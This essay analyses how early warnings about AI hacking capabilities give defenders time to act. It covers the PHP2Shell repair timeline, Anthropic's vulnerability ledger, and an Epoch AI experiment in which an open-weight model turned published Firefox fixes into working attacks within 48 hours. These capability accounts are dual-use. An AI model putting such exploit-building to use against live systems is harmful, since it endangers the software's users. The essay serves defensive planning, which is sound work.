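The August announcement was a late warning about skills that closed models had already shown. Defenders who had acted on the Mythos announcement had by then been preparing for four months. But the August announcement gave everyone a score and an expected release date, while the forecast had given only a range of months. A security team could use that date to decide which repairs to finish first.

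A pause before publication is also the developer's last chance to change the model or cancel the release. Outsiders can use the pause too. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 in the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights.

Two weeks is too short for most other purposes. Partners can scan their most important code and start on repairs, but their customers also need time to install the fixes. Z.AI could strengthen its safeguards in that time, but it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights. The download page for *GLM-5.3* later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three versions that other people had trained further.

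People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the published weights. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang changes its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos is probably right about the first months, when a longer pause would help most. But Z.AI alone decided how long its pause would be, and a competitor could have published a similar model in the meantime.

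### The cryptography results of November and December

Disclosure worked unusually well in one case late in 2026, partly because few people needed to be told. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography. It relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to stay secure against quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

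The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Software could check the proofs, so others could verify them without having to trust Anthropic. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an expert panel, found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Its first assessment also dates from November, so its members had presumably seen the work in advance. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

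That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of other, unpublished discoveries, which affect the cryptography in use now. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these were separate from Anthropic's papers. The US officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The lattice results were safe to publish because they did not break the standards, and publication let cryptographers everywhere start looking for improvements and defences. Organisations can't judge for themselves how urgent the other discoveries are, so they have to trust the officials. But they can still act, because the details wouldn't change the advice and replacement standards already exist. A short warning with clear instructions can therefore end the notice delay even when the finding stays secret.

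Conditions are rarely as favourable in hacking and biology as they are in encryption, where a handful of standards bodies can tell the whole world which methods to use. No single body can tell every company which of its systems a new model will be able to break into.

### Reasons to stay silent

Developers have a good reason to hide the details of an unrepaired flaw, since attackers could use them at once, but much less reason to hide that a model is good at finding flaws. Disclosing this can do some harm, because thieves learn which company is worth robbing, and a government with a secret stock of flaws might use them before defenders find them. But most criminals can't do much with the news that a closed model has completed a simulated attack, while defenders can start preparing.

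Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding how a model works than for withholding what it can do. A test score would help rivals very little, unlike much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Developers also have legal reasons to stay silent. A written warning could help prove in court that a company knew its product was dangerous. The June shutdown may have added to this fear, because a report about a fairly minor weakness led to the suspension of two models. Anthropic has asked for a transparent legal process for such decisions. Developers would probably report more readily if the law also protected reports made in good faith, so that telling the government about a problem was less risky than hiding it.

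When a developer stays silent, most of the harm falls on other people. Defenders lost six weeks with Mythos Preview, though not all of that time would have been useful to them, because Anthropic's staff were still finding out what the model could do. An early warning might also have been wrong, and people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Still, because a developer can correct a mistaken warning but defenders can't recover lost weeks, there is a stronger case for warning them early, stating the uncertainty openly, and sending scores when they are ready.

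A security researcher told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses the best American models to learn how AI skills such as finding flaws and manipulating people are developing. He worries that if access is restricted, defenders will have fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. Published test results replace only some of this experience, because the testers choose the tasks.

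### Warnings from companies with something to sell

Many people complain that these warnings are also marketing, and they have a point. Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview while setting a price for it. OpenAI's announcement of trusted access includes praise from Cisco, Intel and other security partners. Some sceptics also have products to sell. AISLE, for example, claims that its own system beats Mythos on several tasks.

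A warning can be true even when the company giving it has a commercial motive, and work by AISI and Epoch AI largely confirmed the warning about Mythos Preview. Companies' own figures need more careful reading. Anthropic reports CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for its Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks. A reader who missed the note could easily conclude that Anthropic's model was well ahead.

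Open-weight developers can have the opposite motive, to make a model sound safe enough to release. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but this was true only in comparison with an unfiltered version. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 gave defenders a much better idea of the danger, but it came out 34 days after Moonshot published the weights.

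## Whether the warning is long enough to act on

Defenders who heard about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 had 211 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether that was long enough depends on how long the protective work takes. Software security is the best field for checking this, because the dates of both model releases and repairs are known.

A software flaw stays dangerous until people have found it, reported it to the software's maintainers, written a fix, shipped the fix to users and installed it. Most organisations control only the last step and can't start it until others have finished the first four.

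### A repair from start to finish

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). In 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the dates. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme and reported the attack on 11 August. The foundation made the repair its top priority that day. The fix came out on 21 October, though *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the biggest web hosts got it earlier.

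Nobody can say when everyone will have installed it. Many server operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine, Poireault's outlet, also reported a finding by Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If that holds for PHP users, the whole repair looks like this:

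| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 30 July to 11 August | 12 days |
| Reporting | 11 August | same day |
| Writing and shipping the fix | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Installing | from 21 October | about 91 days |
| Total | | about 174 days |

A repair this long fits into 211 days if it starts by mid-May. Calif started at the end of July, so the typical user would finish around 20 January 2027, eleven weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

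The deadline may also have come earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), treats GLM-5.3 as the open model that ended closed models' head start in building exploits. Z.AI published its weights in late August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. Measured against that date, even a repair that began on 7 April would have finished about a month late.

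The table also leaves out the longest delay. A PHP developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the team needed a consensus to choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure and blames a lack of resources as well. Anthropic's warning in April evidently didn't settle the argument, even though the foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos that year, and it took a demonstrated attack in August to do so.

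### What a leak does to the schedule

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, someone posted the identifiers of the two PHP flaws on the forum Hacker News and described what the flaws would let an attacker do. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. British and EU cybersecurity agencies issued emergency advisories, and European governments began taking servers offline, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

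This leak did limited damage because it came 70 days into a 71-day repair. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that somebody publicly disclosed another PHP flaw on 23 October, when the fix was not due until 19 November. Attackers therefore had 27 days to read about the flaw before users could install a fix.

Attackers can also discover secret flaws without a leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker thinks they either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. The second explanation is quite plausible, because OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day as Calif, and a third company, Wiz, reported it 13 days later.

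Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before it discloses a flaw it has reported to them. In 2027, it will cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the deadline is changing because a flaw doesn't stay secret for long when several people search the same code with similar AI tools. PHP's 71-day repair would have met the old deadline but missed the new 30-day deadline by 41 days.

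### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the version of 2 November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 37,966 |
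| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of these: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Of these: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of these: reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these: marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the distinct, valid flaws in the ledger were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since 8 September but only 15 fixes.

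The ledger misses a lot of repair work, though. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, including cases where they never answered the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's partners repair in their own products. Anthropic said in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

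Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else found and fixed first, so users are safe even though the ledger lists no fix. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, so a two-month trend may partly reflect when its staff entered the data. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone but doesn't make its count wrong. Even by the more favorable figure, almost nine in ten reported flaws have no published fix. The ledger can't show how many users have installed the available fixes.

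The steps that people do by hand cause the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company found over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years. Anthropic has started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the checking to volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. Nineteen of those weren't security flaws, and the other six were minor ones.

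PHP's security team has the same problem. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that someone on the team reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July and October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project did this for all 120 of its findings, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But checking also takes time, so it moves the delay earlier rather than removing it.

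### Fixes that help attackers

Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users can install it. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who still run the old version. This used to take considerable skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave the task to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Every attack took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, so the first attack costs far more than the next one.

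The forecast gives defenders months to find and repair flaws before a capable open model exists. Once one exists, defenders have perhaps two days to install each fix after it is published, but installation typically takes three months. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues doubt that even this is fast enough. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship.

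### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November that this share had stayed near 1.4% by VulnCheck's count, even though more than twice as many flaws had been recorded as in all of 2025. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 70 of the 4,866 unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Maintainers could repair those 70 well within the warning time if they knew which ones they were.

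However, when the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. The share could also rise later, since attackers need time to adopt new tools. Attackers have used two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, but many of the 442 have been public for only a few months.

Defenders can use open models too. Most of the later Firefox attacks depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch's researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the experiment also made Firefox safer. Fasano and colleagues mostly warn about GLM-5.3 but agree that its abilities can help defenders.

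Nathan Lambert, who had argued in April against alarm over open models, went further in early autumn. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more security incidents, but he expected an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of a difference. He said the people raising the alarm had made a falsifiable prediction that was set up to fail.

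A run of serious disclosures followed, including PHP2Shell, that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is "nervous about it" and isn't a security expert. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still thinks people are good at muddling through, and that open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders. He notes that a flaw in Firefox is only one part of an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

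Lambert is right that no capable open model has caused a catastrophe so far. But the quiet autumn is poor evidence of what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent almost five months searching and repairing their software, some of them with Mythos. They would not have had that time if the weights had come out in April. We would expect a quiet autumn if the danger was exaggerated, but also if the warning worked.

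### When to start

An organisation that hears a warning can start the protective work now or wait, perhaps for the next budget. It should start now if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that, if the organisation waits, the open model comes out before the work is finished. *H* is the harm that starting now would avoid in that case, and *C* is the extra cost of starting now. *H* must be discounted because most organisations with a flaw are never attacked through it.

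A hypothetical water company needs six months to complete its repair programme. A closed developer has a model with a new hacking capability internally for two months before releasing it. An open-weight model with the same capability follows four to seven months after that release, with every date in that range equally likely. Each month the company is unprotected after the open release costs it $300,000 on average, including the chance that nobody attacks. The company can start repairs at once, for an extra $250,000 in overtime and contractors, or wait two months and start without that expense.

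| Notice delay | Preparation time | Chance of finishing late if it starts at once | Chance of finishing late if it waits (*p*) | Expected harm avoided by starting at once (*p* × *H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 to 9 months | 0% | 67% | $200,000 |
| 1 month | 5 to 8 months | 33% | 100% | $400,000 |
| 2 months (day of release) | 4 to 7 months | 67% | 100% | $550,000 |
| 3 months | 3 to 6 months | 100% | 100% | $600,000 |

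In the first row, waiting makes the company late in two cases out of three, by an average of one month in those cases. The expected harm is two thirds of $300,000, or $200,000, which is less than $250,000, so the company can afford to wait. With a notice delay of a month or more, it should start at once. In the last row, the company will miss the deadline whatever it does, but it should still start at once because that cuts its time without protection by two months.

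The table assumes that the warning is correct. If the company thinks there is only a probability *q* that the capability is real and will spread, it should start at once when *q* × *p* × *H* > *C*. If notice comes a month after release, *q* has to be above about 63%. If notice comes on the day of release, 45% is enough, so the company should act even if it thinks the warning is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

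In practice the threshold is often lower, because many repairs are worth doing anyway. If half of the $250,000 goes on equipment the company would soon have had to replace, the extra cost of acting on a false alarm is closer to $125,000.

### False alarms and lost credibility

A false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next warning. Suppose an agency is deciding whether to warn a thousand companies like the one above, all with a one-month notice delay. Counting only the companies' own costs, it should issue the warning if the chance that it is correct is above 63%. A company that ignores a genuine warning saves the $250,000 but suffers $400,000 more harm, a net loss of $150,000. If a false alarm would also make a tenth of the companies ignore the next genuine warning, the threshold rises to about 64%, and if it would make half of them ignore it, to about 68%. The risk of losing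 credibility is therefore a poor reason to withhold a well-supported finding, though it does justify care when the evidence is weak.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted to flaws in PHP. The mass attacks that many people expected did not follow, but the flaws were real and attackers were already trying to use them. Whittaker attributes the lack of mass attacks to early fixes for the biggest hosts and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Some of the reaction may still have been excessive, because the person who leaked the flaws gave them the maximum severity score of 10, while PHP's own team rated them 9.2.

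AI-generated reports have already lost some trust by exaggerating severity. By one count that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because they were getting so many. This saves them work but lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

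Lambert makes a similar complaint about warnings to the public. He argues that the public came to believe an open Mythos would be a disaster, and that this matters more than the exact words anyone used. He has a point, but forecasters can limit the damage by naming the test, the expected dates and the probability. Events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and readers can check this only if the forecaster gave the number from the start.

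### What fits into the warning

If open-weight models match a closed model four to seven months after its release, and defenders get notice on release day, they can comfortably do some jobs in that time but cannot do others at all.

| Task | Time it takes | Fits into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and shipping a fix for one known flaw | 27 to 71 days for PHP | yes |
| Installing a published fix | typically three months | yes, but attackers may need only two days |
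| The whole repair, from finding the flaw to installing the fix | about 174 days for PHP | only if the lag is near six months or longer |
| Reviewing Anthropic's remaining candidate flaws | almost two years at the 2026 pace | no |

The first fix may also be incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP released patches for seven critical flaws on 19 November, and that one of the patches completed the October repair of PHP2Shell. Everyone who had installed the October fix had to update again four weeks later, so a plan that uses every day of the warning leaves no time for a second update.

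Some work has to begin before anyone finds a dangerous capability, because it determines how long everything else takes. An organisation that keeps a list of the software it runs can quickly check whether it uses PHP in an emergency. Automatic updates can shorten the three months of installing to days. Maintainers need money and trained staff before the reports arrive, and replacing equipment that no longer gets security updates can take longer than any lag measured so far. PHP's security team now decides by majority vote when it can't agree, which would have been just as useful in 2024. None of this depends on knowing which capability will come next, so there is no reason to wait for a test result.
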